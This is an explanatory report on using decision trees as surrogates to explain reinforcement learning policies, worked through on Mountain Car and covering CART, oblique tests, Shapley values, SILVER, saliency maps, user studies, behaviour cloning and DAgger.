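# Explaining a Reinforcement Learning Policy with a Decision Tree: What the Tree Shows and What It Misses

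## Policies, decision trees and surrogates

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation the agent may meet. The policy is usually a neural network, which nobody can read like a set of instructions. One workaround is to train a decision tree, a small flow chart of yes-or-no tests, to copy the network's choices, and then read the tree. Such a tree is called a surrogate, and what it shows may not hold for the network.

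### States, actions and policies

A state is a list of features, meaning the numbers or categories that describe the situation at one moment. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward follows, a number that scores the step. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes deterministic policies, which map each state to one action, from stochastic policies, which map it to probabilities over actions. The return is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode, one run from start to finish. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, write it with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less:

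G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 1 this is the plain sum.

Mountain Car, a test problem from Andrew Moore's 1990 doctoral thesis, is small enough to work through by hand. A car with a weak engine sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. In the version that Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* defines (Gymnasium is a widely used library of such problems), the state has two features: position, from −1.2 to 0.6, and velocity, from −0.07 to 0.07, with negative values for leftward motion. The actions are push left, no push and push right. At each step the new velocity is

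velocity + push − 0.0025 · cos(3 · position),

where the push is −0.001, 0 or 0.001, and the position then changes by the new velocity. The car starts at rest somewhere between −0.6 and −0.4. The flag stands at 0.5. Every step costs a reward of −1 and the episode stops after 200 steps, so the return is simply minus the number of steps, and a car that never arrives scores −200.

The visited states of a policy are the states it reaches when it runs, together with how often it reaches each one, and they depend heavily on the policy. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, trained a Mountain Car network with a short-sighted reward for moving right. The trained network pushes right on every step, and it reached the flag in none of 1,024 episodes because gravity pulls the car back down the slope harder than the engine pushes it up. The car rocks on the lower slope, and by the equations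 of motion it never gets much farther left than where it started. The network still has an output for position −1.0, but watching it drive won't show what that output is.

### Why the weights do not read as a rule

Kundu's network has two inputs, two layers of 64 units and three outputs, for a total of 4,547 numbers. To choose an action, it multiplies position and velocity by 128 of these numbers, adds 64 more, and squashes each of the 64 sums. It then repeats the process with the next 4,160 numbers, uses the rest to compute three outputs, and picks the action with the largest output. In a trained network, a great many of the numbers affect every decision, and there may be no small group that corresponds to a rule such as "push right when moving right". Their order is also arbitrary, since reordering the units of a hidden layer along with their connections changes the list of weights but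 not the policy. Controllers that aren't neural networks can have the same problem. The Mountain Car controller in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020) is an array of 151,941 numbers, for a problem with two features.

Language models can now partly interpret a policy network's weights. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, the weights of four networks trained on simple control tasks and asked which task each came from. It was right in 7 of 20 attempts in one experimental design and 6 of 20 in another, and its most common answer was a guess from the number of inputs and outputs. It did much better on the network that always pushes right, correctly diagnosing the fault when given the weights, the environment's source code and one recorded episode. A very simple policy can therefore be recognizable from its weights, at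 least to a language model, but this still falls short of a description that a person can check.

### A tree for Mountain Car

A decision tree consists of inner nodes and leaves. Each inner node tests the state, typically by comparing one feature with a fixed number called the threshold, and has two branches, one for yes and one for no. Each leaf holds an action. To use the tree, one starts at the top and follows the branch that matches each test's result until reaching a leaf. The depth of the tree is the largest number of tests on any path from the top to a leaf. *1-2-3-Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines trees for policies this way.

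For Mountain Car, one test is enough:

```
velocity < 0?
 ├─ yes → push left
 └─ no  → push right
```

The rule is to push the car in the direction it is already moving. The car cannot drive straight up the hill, but pushing it along its direction of motion adds speed, so each swing carries it higher. In Kundu's test, this rule brought the car to the flag in all 1,024 episodes.

At zero velocity, "the direction you are moving" is undefined. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) handles this case with a random action. A tree has to assign it to one side of a split, and the choice matters a little because every episode starts at rest. Kundu found that networks that push left from rest lose about 11 steps on average. They also failed one episode in 1,024, in which the car backed into the left wall and ran out of time. The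 tree above therefore pushes right from rest.

If we draw the state space as a rectangle, with position on the horizontal axis and velocity on the vertical axis, the test is a horizontal line at velocity zero. The action is left below the line and right on or above it, regardless of position.

Some networks compute exactly such a tree. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) works through an example with two inputs and a single hidden unit. The unit outputs the second input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's three outputs are 0.001, 0 and the value of that unit, and the policy takes the action with the largest output. It therefore takes the first action when the second input is at most 0.001 and the third action otherwise. If the second input is velocity and the actions are left, idle and right,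 this is the Mountain Car tree with its threshold moved from 0 to 0.001. The paper also plots the regions of constant action for deeper Mountain Car networks, which become more complicated as layers are added.

Consider, then, an invented network that nearly follows the one-test tree but reverses its push slightly early, just before the car stops and turns:

| Part of the state space | One-test tree | Invented network |
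|---|---|---|
| Position below −0.8, still drifting left at a speed of 0.005 or less | left | right |
| Position above −0.2, at rest or still drifting right at 0.005 or less | right | left |
| Everywhere else | direction of motion, right from rest | the same |

On a diagram, the two exceptions are thin strips along the line of zero velocity. When the network controls the car, the car typically crosses a strip in a step or two at each reversal. The early push barely changes the car's energy because the car is hardly moving, so the network should climb the hill about as well as the tree.

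The tree and the network do not behave alike from every starting state. Suppose the car starts at position 0.45 with velocity 0.004, close to the flag and moving slowly towards it. The slope is flat enough there that the engine is stronger than gravity. With the tree in control, the car reaches the flag in eight steps, but with the network it turns round on the third step and rolls back into the valley. How much this difference matters depends on how often the car arrives there so slowly, which the tree alone cannot show.

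### How a learner grows a tree

Nobody writes surrogate trees by hand. A learning algorithm grows them from recorded pairs of a state and the action that the network chose there (how to collect good pairs is a subject of its own). The standard algorithm is CART, short for Classification and Regression Trees, and scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the manual of a common machine-learning library, sets it out. At each node CART tries every feature j with candidate thresholds t. Each candidate splits the n recorded states at the node into n_left states with feature j at or below t, and n_right states above it. CART scores the split by the weighted impurity of the two groups:

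G = (n_left / n) · H(left) + (n_right / n) · H(right)

H measures how mixed the actions in a group are. A common choice is the Gini impurity, the sum over actions k of p_k(1 − p_k), where p_k is the share of the group's states with action k. It is zero when every state in the group has the same action. CART takes the split with the lowest G and repeats the procedure inside each group. It stops splitting a group when the group is pure or has too few states, or when the tree reaches a maximum depth.

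Suppose we record 100 states while the invented network drives, 50 with negative velocity and 50 without, and two states in each group fall in the strips. The negative-velocity group then has 48 left actions and 2 right actions, and the other group has the reverse. Before any split, the impurity G is 0.5. Splitting on velocity at zero lowers it to 2 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.077. If the left half of the valley has 30 lefts and 20 rights and the right half has the reverse, splitting on position lowers G only to 0.48, so CART splits on velocity.

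If the maximum depth is 1, the tree stops growing after its first test. Each leaf takes the majority action, so the tree doesn't show the four exceptions. With a maximum depth of 3, the tree can include all of them, and it reproduces the invented network exactly with five tests and six leaves. A reader who sees only the smaller tree can't tell whether the network has no exceptions or the depth limit excluded them.

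CART is greedy: it chooses the best split at each step without looking ahead. Finding the best possible tree is NP-complete, so an exact search is impractical for all but small problems. A greedy search can miss simple rules, however. Suppose a policy pushes right when position and velocity are both high or both low, and left otherwise. If the four combinations are equally common, splitting either feature at its midpoint leaves the impurity at 0.5. Neither split improves the greedy score, even though using both would reproduce the policy. According to the scikit-learn documentation, trees learn rules of this type badly, and small changes in the data can produce a completely different tree.

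### Axis-aligned and oblique tests

All the tests so far compare one feature with one threshold. Their boundaries run parallel to the axes of the diagram, and a tree built only from them is axis-aligned. An oblique tree may also test a weighted sum of several features. In Mountain Car such a test could be

velocity − 0.01 · position < 0.005.

This tilts the boundary. It still lies at zero velocity at position −0.5, but it is at −0.005 at position −1.0 and at 0.005 at position 0. A car that follows this test reverses its push a little before it stops on either slope, which is roughly what the invented network does. One oblique test captures much of a pattern that took four extra axis-aligned tests, because an axis-aligned tree can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase.

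The gain can be large when several features matter at once. For CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, Kundu describes a controller that computes

1.0 · (cart position) + 1.7 · (cart velocity) + 19 · (pole angle) + 3.5 · (angular velocity)

and pushes one way or the other according to the sign. That is an oblique tree of depth 1, and it earned the maximum return of 500. The trouble is in the reading. "Velocity below zero" means something to anybody, while a sum of a distance, an angle and two speeds takes some work, and the sizes of the weights depend on the units. Researchers have not settled on one side: of the 17 works with surrogate trees in Saulières's survey, seven use linear functions of the features as tests.

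### Surrogate or controller

The same tree can be a surrogate, which explains a network that stays in control, or it can be the controller itself. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a surrogate example on Mountain Car, where trees of depth 2 to 9 copy a deep Q-network, which estimates the return to expect from each action. Some of the trees performed about as well as the network with a fraction of its parameters. A tree is the controller when the agent learned a tree from the start, as in ten further works that Saulières counts, or when somebody replaced the network with the copy.

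If the tree is the controller, a correct reading of it always gives the action the agent will take, even though the tree's rule may be a bad one and may earn less return than the network. A surrogate tree only imitates the network that controls the agent, so it describes the agent incorrectly wherever the two choose different actions. Good performance by the surrogate is therefore weak evidence that it explains the network, since two policies can both get the car to the flag while choosing different actions.

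A tree can agree with a policy in nearly every state the policy visits and still mispredict its return. One of the Mountain Car networks that Claude wrote for Kundu chooses the same action as the velocity rule in 95% of the states it visits, but its mean return is −103.7, against −119.5 for the rule on the same 100 episodes. As a surrogate for that network, the one-test tree therefore predicts most actions correctly but overestimates the length of the climb by about 16 steps on average. These figures also contradict *Human Engagement*, which calls the velocity rule optimal. For the invented network, the tree's error is that it ignores position, which affects the network's actions, though only in two thin strips.

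The claims "the car reaches the flag", "position is irrelevant" and "the car pushes right whenever it moves right" may all be true of a tree, but each needs its own argument before anyone makes it about the network. The rest of this report covers which claims about the tree also hold for the network, and what evidence is needed to show that they do.

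## Explaining one decision and explaining the whole policy

Claims about a policy differ in how many states they cover. "At position −0.5 with velocity 0.03, the car pushes right" covers one state, and anyone who can run the network can check it with a single query. "The car pushes right whenever its velocity is zero or more" covers half the state space. Explanations differ in the same way. A local explanation gives the reason the controller (the trained policy in charge of the agent) chose one action in one state. A global explanation describes how the controller acts across all the states it may meet.

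### From one state to a region

The one-test tree for Mountain Car supports both readings. As a global explanation, its right-hand leaf is the statement

for every state with velocity ≥ 0, the action is push right.

As a local explanation, the rule "push right if velocity is not below zero" means that the car pushes right at position −0.5 and velocity 0.03 because its velocity is not below zero. As a global explanation, it means that the car pushes right in every state where velocity is not below zero, so a single such state with a different action refutes it. Finding states that agree with the rule cannot prove the global explanation, because the region contains infinitely many states and a finite number of them proves nothing about the rest.

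The invented network, which follows the tree except in two thin strips, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose somebody divides the rectangle of states into a ten-by-ten grid and queries the network at the centre of each box. The centres closest to the line of zero velocity have a speed of 0.007, but the strips end at 0.005, so all 100 answers agree with the one-test tree. Each answer is correct for its own state, but together they wrongly suggest that the network always pushes in the direction of motion. Random sampling helps somewhat, but the strips take up only 2.4% of the rectangle, so 100 states drawn uniformly at random still miss both strips about 9% of the time.

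Extending the result from the sampled states to the whole region requires an assumption about the states in between, such as that the network's outputs change slowly. If the output for "right" leads the others by m in some state, and this lead can shrink by at most L per unit of distance, then the network pushes right everywhere within a distance of m/L. If enough of these discs overlap to cover a region, the local results combine into a global one. But this requires establishing L, which may be so large that the discs are tiny. An easier option is to draw states at random and claim only that the network follows the rule in most of the region, rather than in every state.

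A surrogate tree relies on a similar assumption. Each leaf takes the majority action among the recorded states in its region and assigns it to the whole region, including parts with no recorded states.

### Reasons for a single decision

A local explanation can easily name the action, but users generally want a reason too. Most of the work on local explanation that Saulières reviews uses saliency maps, counterfactual states or model-agnostic methods, which work for any kind of policy. Shapley values are a common model-agnostic method.

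**Saliency maps** apply when the state is an image, such as a frame of a video game. The explanation is the same image with a heat map on top that marks the pixels most important for the decision. "Important" has several meanings. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, distinguish four methods:

- Jacobian saliency computes the derivative of the network's outputs with respect to each pixel.
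- Perturbation saliency blurs a small region and measures how much the policy's output changes.
- Object saliency finds whole objects in the image, masks them one at a time, and measures the change in the estimated return of the actions.
- Attention saliency displays the weights that some networks compute internally to favour certain parts of the image.

Blurring and masking produce pictures that never occur in the game, so we may not learn much about a network's ordinary behaviour from how it responds to them.

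Atrey and colleagues also surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, from 11 of the papers, that cited saliency maps as evidence. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent focuses on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 claims came with further experimental evidence. For one, the researchers had collected more maps from further runs of the game, and for the other two they had changed what was on the screen and watched how the agent responded. Some claims were impossible to test, for example that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. The survey dates from 2019, and practice may have improved since.

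Atrey and colleagues ran one of their own tests on Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A popular explanation is that trained agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and then aim at it. In one frame, the saliency map lights up the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks from left to right, and in a second version also mirrored the ball and paddle. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the bright patch should have moved with the tunnel, but it did not. The original map may well have accurately shown how the network responds to that frame, but the claim that the agent aims at tunnels covers every frame with a tunnel, so one map could not support it.

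**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide the earnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the n features of the state, and the earnings are the policy's output. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, give the value of feature i as

φᵢ = Σ over C of [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where C runs over all sets of features that leave out i, and |C| is the number of features in C. The term v(C) is the output one would expect from the policy knowing only the features in C. Li and colleagues define it as the average action over the visited states that share those feature values. So φᵢ is the average change in the expected action when we learn feature i, over all orders in which we could learn the features.

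With two features, both weights in the formula are ½ and we can do the sum by hand. We code push left as −1 and push right as 1, let the one-test tree control the car, and assume that the car moves left and right equally often overall. We then take two states with velocity 0.03. One is at position −0.5, which the car crosses equally often in both directions. The other is at position 0.4, which we assume the car crosses only when moving right, on its way to the flag.

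| | Position −0.5 | Position 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| v(nothing known) | 0 | 0 |
| v(position known) | 0 | 1 |
| v(velocity known) | 1 | 1 |
| v(both known) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of velocity | 1 | ½ |
| Shapley value of position | 0 | ½ |

At position −0.5, velocity correctly gets all the credit. At position 0.4, position gets half, although the tree never tests it. Near the flag one can guess the velocity from the position, and this definition of v gives credit to an informative feature whether or not the policy uses it. Filling in the missing velocity without regard to the position would give position a value of zero, but it would mean querying the policy in states the car never reaches. How to define v is therefore a choice, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) argues that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning were incorrect or incomplete.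 Shapley values also require much more computation as the number of features grows, because each subset of features needs its own average. Two features have 4 subsets, but 16 have 65,536. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, treat this computation as an obstacle to practical use and propose a faster approximation.

A **counterfactual** explains an action by giving a nearby state, ideally the nearest one, where the controller would act differently. Two policies can take the same action in a state but have different counterfactuals. Suppose the car is at position −1.0 with velocity −0.02, where the one-test tree and the invented network both push left. The nearest state with a different action has velocity 0 for the tree and velocity −0.005, where the strip begins, for the network.

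"Nearest" also depends on how one measures distance. At position −0.78 with velocity −0.003, the invented network pushes left, but it would push right if the car were 0.02 farther left or if its velocity were 0.003 higher. The velocity change is smaller in raw numbers, but the position change is smaller as a share of the feature's range (1.1% against 2.1%). The choice of scale therefore determines whether the explanation mentions position or velocity.

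### Three kinds of global explanation

Amitai and Amir (2024), in *A Survey of Global Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, sort global explanations into three kinds:

- readable representations of the policy, or of the environment's states and transitions;
- demonstrations, which show the agent acting in a selection of situations;
- sets of logical rules that describe the policy.

For Mountain Car, the one-test tree is a readable representation, a video of the car reversing at the end of a swing is a demonstration, and "if the velocity is negative, push left" is a rule. These categories overlap. For example, every path from the top of a surrogate tree to a leaf is an if-then rule, so one can always rewrite the tree as a list of rules.

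Demonstrations are a rather different sort of thing, because they consist of examples. A viewer who watches ten clips has seen ten stretches of behaviour and has to guess the rest, so the quality of the explanation depends on which clips the viewer gets. A widely used method called HIGHLIGHTS ranks states by importance. In the version that Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used for a driving game, the importance of a state s is

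I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over the actions a,

where Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects after taking action a in state s. A large gap means that a wrong action there costs much of the future reward, and such a state is called critical. If the one-test tree drives the Mountain Car, standing still at position 0.45, just short of the flag, would rank high, since a single push to the left there sends the car back into the valley. A mistake in the middle of a fast swing would cost much less.

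Besides HIGHLIGHTS, Gajcin and Dusparic list methods that pick states the agent visits very often or very rarely, or states where it is especially confident or indecisive. They add that summaries suit visual tasks but work poorly for agents such as personal assistants, whose inputs are hard to show in a clip.

### SILVER: a global rule made from Shapley values

Li and colleagues argue that Shapley values can build trust but do not let a user reproduce or predict the agent's behaviour, because each set of values covers one state. Their method, SILVER, tries to assemble a global rule from them:

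1. Run the trained network and record the states it visits.
2. Compute the Shapley values of all features in each recorded state. This gives one list of numbers per state, the Shapley vector.
3. Sort the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre.
4. Find vectors about equally far from two centres and look up the states they came from. These are the boundary states.
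5. Fit a linear function to the boundary states by regression. Its sign decides between the two actions.

On CartPole, the resulting rules earned the maximum return of 500 for all three networks that Li and colleagues tested. Over 10 episodes of Mountain Car, the rules for two of the networks earned more than the networks themselves, and the rule for the third earned slightly less.

The Mountain Car rules are short enough to check. Writing x for position and v for velocity, and naming each network after its training algorithm, the car pushes left when

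- DQN: v < 0.013x + 0.0033
- PPO: v < 0.35x − 0.3
- A2C: v < 0.003x − 0.12

and pushes right otherwise. The DQN rule makes sense. It is an oblique test that stays close to the velocity rule. The other two are odd. In Gymnasium's units the position is at most 0.6, which makes the right-hand side at most −0.09 for PPO and about −0.118 for A2C. The velocity never falls below −0.07, so under these two rules the car never pushes left at all. A car that always pushes right stays in the valley, as Kundu's network showed, and yet these are the two rules that reportedly beat their networks. Perhaps the coefficients apply to rescaled features, or perhaps there is an error in them. Either way, a rule this short is easy to read and can still mislead.

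It is also unclear how much the Shapley values contribute. In any state, they add up to the chosen action minus the average action. With two actions, the vectors for left and right therefore lie on separate parallel planes for any network, so this separation doesn't show where in the state space the network switches actions. That information comes from the boundary states in step 4, and drawing a straight line through them assumes that the boundary is also straight between them. This is a good assumption when the boundary is nearly straight, but the invented network's boundary is a staircase with three levels, and the line would cut across its corners.

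Later work changed the original method. SILVER assigns each boundary state an action based on the clusters. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, point out that this does not work with more than two actions, so they query the network for the action instead. For the game Ms. Pac-Man, which has 9 actions and therefore 36 pairs of actions, they fitted a decision tree to only 36 boundary states. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, drop the boundary states and fit the tree to every state and action they recorded. They still compute Shapley values, but only to comment on the result, so the latest version no longer builds its global rule from local explanations.

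### A path as a local explanation

Once you have a global tree, you can get a local explanation for any state by listing the tests on its path to a leaf. For the car at position −1.0 with velocity −0.02, the explanation from the one-test tree is "push left, because the velocity is below zero".

This explains the network only where the tree and the network agree, and agreeing on the action in that one state is not enough. The invented network also pushes left at velocity −0.02. But the "because" is a claim about a region, since it implies that a velocity below zero is sufficient for pushing left. At the same position with velocity −0.003, the network pushes right, so the tree's reason doesn't hold for the network. For it to hold, the two have to agree throughout the leaf's region, or at least in the part the reader cares about.

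A path can even give a poor reason for the tree's own choice. The following tree is one way to write out the invented network exactly:

```
velocity < 0?
 ├─ yes → position < −0.8?
 │         ├─ yes → velocity < −0.005?
 │         │         ├─ yes → push left
 │         │         └─ no  → push right
 │         └─ no  → push left
 └─ no  → position > −0.2?
           ├─ yes → velocity > 0.005?
           │         ├─ yes → push right
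           │         └─ no  → push left
           └─ no  → push right
```

At position −1.0 with velocity −0.02, the path is "velocity below 0, position below −0.8, velocity below −0.005". The position doesn't affect the action here, because this tree pushes left at every position once the velocity is below −0.005, but a reader of the path would naturally conclude that it does. The matching path on the other side has the same defect, so two of the six paths include a needless position test. If the tree compared velocity with ±0.005 before testing position, it would compute the same policy without these tests.

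Reordering the tests does not always remove the unneeded ones. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that for some functions even the smallest possible tree must have paths with unneeded tests, and that there can be arbitrarily many of them. They found such paths in trees from several learning algorithms, including ones that search for optimal trees, and in textbook trees. An earlier paper, *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), analyzes a textbook tree with only two tests and three paths, where one path has an unneeded test.

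Unnecessary features in a path are easy to remove. Izza and colleagues define an explanation of a path as a set of its features that guarantees the outcome, where dropping any one feature would break the guarantee. Their algorithms find such a set in polynomial time, and the running time is negligible in practice. Anyone who uses a surrogate tree to explain single decisions should probably run one of these algorithms first. Doing so simplifies the explanation of the tree's decision but doesn't show whether the network agrees with it.

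### Trees that cover one state's future

A tree can explain a whole policy, but so can SILVER's linear rules. Trees can also be local, like those that Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) build in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*. Their nodes contain actions instead of tests. The top node is the action the controller takes in the current state, the nodes below it are the actions it may take next, depending on how the environment responds, and so on to a fixed depth.

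To build such a tree, Mern and colleagues simulate many runs of the controller from the current state. After each step, they group the runs by the controller's next action, and each group becomes a node. If there would be too many groups, they merge runs with rarer actions into the group whose action is closest to the controller's own choice, for instance the one that reduces the expected return least. This merging can make the tree differ from the controller, and the user sets how much difference to allow. Each node also shows the probability of reaching it, an estimate of the return, and some example states. They had in mind a person who has to approve an action before it happens, such as a security analyst, and wants to know what the system is likely to do afterwards.

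Mountain Car has no randomness after the start, so a tree of this kind shrinks to a single chain. From position 0.45 with velocity 0.004, where the two policies differ, the one-test tree's chain consists of pushes to the right, while the invented network's begins with pushes to the left, so the difference is easy to see. But neither chain shows what happens on the far left of the valley at high speed.

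The trees built by Mern and colleagues are "local" in the sense that they cover only states the controller can reach from the present one, some of which may look nothing like it. Methods such as LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, instead alter the input's features slightly and query the policy on the results. Mern and colleagues object that for control tasks this samples states that don't matter, and that small changes in the sampled points can produce very different linear models.

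### Studies with people

Whether any of this helps people is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what researchers ask them to do.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested demonstrations and saliency maps together. Participants watched clips of agents playing Pacman, then picked the better of two agents and described an agent's strategy. Some saw clips chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids near-duplicates, and others saw clips of situations that were simply likely to come up. In both groups, some participants also saw saliency maps. Participants who saw the HIGHLIGHTS clips did better on both tasks and were more satisfied. The saliency maps helped some participants identify what information an agent relied on, but in most cases made no significant difference.

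The earlier studies that Huber and colleagues review also offer only limited support for saliency maps. In one study of image classifiers, people who saw the maps predicted the classifier's output better than people who didn't, but were still right only about 60% of the time. Two studies of game-playing agents found that the maps gave people no clear advantage in predicting the agent's next action.

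Septon and colleagues replaced the saliency maps with reward decomposition. The agent's network learns a separate estimate of future return for each source of reward, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane, and picks the action whose estimates have the largest sum. The explanation is a bar chart of these estimates. The network uses the same estimates to choose actions, so the explanation, unlike a surrogate, is part of the controller. Septon and colleagues recruited 164 people for a highway driving game and 164 for Pacman, and kept 127 and 159 after screening. Each person saw situations chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or by how often they occur, with or without the bar charts, and was then asked to identify which rewards each agent prioritized.

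The bar charts improved people's answers in both games, while HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman. Combining them was no better overall than the bar charts alone, though it seemed to help when an agent's priorities were close together. For one driving agent that valued speed only somewhat above changing lanes, people with both explanations were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for those with the charts and frequent situations and 26% for those with HIGHLIGHTS clips alone. People's confidence did not match their accuracy well, which is a reason to distrust studies that only ask participants how helpful they found an explanation.

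Three studies looked at people reading trees. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) gave people a 20-by-20 maze and a tree, and asked which way the agent would move from a marked square. Some trees were complete, with an action in every leaf. Others were contrastive, and their leaves could also refer to a simple policy the reader had memorized beforehand ("same as Alice"). Small trees had a depth of 3 and four or five leaves, and large ones had a depth of 5 and nine or ten leaves. All of them matched the policy in over 99% of sampled states, so almost all errors came from the readers. However, the policies were randomly generated rules, not trained agents.

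Of 87 participants, 36 failed the practice questions twice and were excluded from the analysis. The rest answered faster with complete trees when both versions were large or when the complete tree was smaller. When the contrastive tree was smaller, speed did not differ significantly. Accuracy ranged from 83% to 90% for complete trees and from 72% to 92% for contrastive ones, without significant differences. Even people who had passed the practice test in reading trees got a fair number of questions wrong on trees with ten leaves or fewer.

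In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) compared trees with a neural network. They trained the trees by gradual adjustment, as neural networks are trained, and then converted them into ordinary trees with one feature per test. For CartPole, 15 people each received such a tree, a decision list (a tree in which one branch of every test ends in a leaf) and a small neural network, and worked out the action in five states by hand. They rated the tree and the list as more usable than the network and finished faster with both. The network had been greatly simplified to make the arithmetic manageable, and participants who saw the full version afterwards reported that they would have given up. These results concern speed and ratings, and the trees were themselves the policies, not copies of a network,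 so the study doesn't show how well people understand a network through a tree that copies it.

The study in *ReShap* does use a surrogate, a tree that copies a Ms. Pac-Man network. Fifty people received the tree and the feature values of four states, and had to infer the action. An answer was correct if it matched the tree's action rather than the network's. Qian and colleagues measured the agreement between tree and network separately. The study tests simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out a model's output by hand. It is a weak test of understanding, because the 16 features are outputs of an image-processing network and have no names or meanings, so participants were comparing numbers with thresholds.

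The four questions also can't be answered from the printed tree. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, but the example path through the tree starts at feature 13 and then tests features 7 and 11, with thresholds of 0.81, 1.97 and 20.08. The questions do fit the tree in the earlier paper by Qian and Zhao, who ran a similar study with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. That tree tests features 12, 4 and 2, and it leads to action 7 for the second question. Most likely, the questions stayed the same when the tree changed. *ReShap* charts the answers but states no overall accuracy, so it offers little evidence about how well people read the new tree.

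None of these three studies asked people to predict a network from a surrogate tree. They measured how well people read a tree, and how well the tree matches the network must be measured separately. The two measurements can be combined if they use the same states. For example, if a reader predicts the tree's action correctly in 86% of states and the tree matches the network in 95% of them, the reader predicts the network's action correctly in at least 81%, because the two kinds of error together affect at most 19% of the states.

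## How a tree is extracted from a trained policy

A tree learner such as CART is trained on a list of states, each labeled with the controller's action. The labels are easy to get, because anyone who can run the controller can query it in any state. Choosing which states to list and how much weight to give each is harder, and it largely determines where the finished tree agrees with the controller.

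### Plain copying

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, is to run the controller for some episodes, record each state and the action taken there, and fit a tree to the record. It also works with old logs when nobody can query the controller any more.

The record contains only states that the controller visits. If the tree takes control, its first mistake can bring the agent to a state unlike any in the record, where the next action is little better than a guess. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, saw this happen in Super Mario Bros., a game in which Mario has to get past obstacles and gaps. They trained linear classifiers, not trees, to copy a planning program that always jumps over obstacles from some way off. The copy often got stuck right against an obstacle, and more recordings of the planner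 didn't help because the planner never got that close to one.

The damage has a known limit, which Ross and colleagues take from earlier work:

J(copy) ≤ J(controller) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of an episode, T is the number of steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the share of the controller's visited states in which the copy chooses a different action. The chance that the copy makes a first mistake during an episode is at most Tε, and after that it may incur the full cost on each of the remaining steps, so the extra cost is at most T²ε. With 200 steps and one wrong action in 1,000, the extra cost can reach 40, although the copy would average only 0.2 mistakes per episode if it stayed among the controller's states. In some tasks, the extra cost does grow with T².

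Later theory is more favourable to plain copying, but probably not for small trees. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, assume that some policy of the permitted kind matches the controller exactly. For a deterministic controller with one fixed rule, copying with a logarithmic loss then avoids the quadratic growth, and running the copy during training brings no general improvement. Their experiments meet the assumption because the copy has the same network architecture as the original. A tree of depth 3 usually can't match a network exactly. Foster and colleagues show that, without an exact match, if the copy is trained to minimize the number of wrong actions, the errors that no permitted policy can avoid may still lower the return by an amount proportional to both the length of the episode and the range of the return.

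In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) separate these unavoidable errors from those caused by too little data or an imperfect search. In a surrogate tree, the depth limit causes the unavoidable errors, which more data and computation cannot remove. A short recording provides too little data, and CART's greedy splitting makes the search imperfect. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that if the copy has to make some mistakes, it must interact with the environment to find out which ones greatly reduce its reward.

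All of this assumes that the tree takes control. A tree that people only read never chooses actions, so its errors cannot compound, and the network's own episodes are the right sample for claims about what the network normally does. The case for the more elaborate methods below is therefore stronger when the tree is to replace the network. When the tree only explains the network, the main benefit of these methods is that they add states slightly off the network's usual path.

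### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. With a tree as the copy, it works like this:

1. Run the controller, record its states and actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Let the newest tree drive and record the states it reaches.
3. Query the controller in each of these states, and store its action instead of the tree's.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and fit a new tree to the whole collection.
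5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the tree that does best on fresh episodes.

If Mario gets stuck against an obstacle in one round, the next round's data include that position and the planner's way out. In a kart-racing game, a copy trained with DAgger no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. Plain copying did not improve with more laps because the laps were all much alike.

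The controller can take some of the actions in step 2, mostly in early rounds. Without this help, a poor first copy may fill the data with examples from a single bad spot. The help made little difference in the Mario experiment, where the copy covered an average distance of 3,030 with it and 2,980 without it, on courses about 4,200 to 4,300 long.

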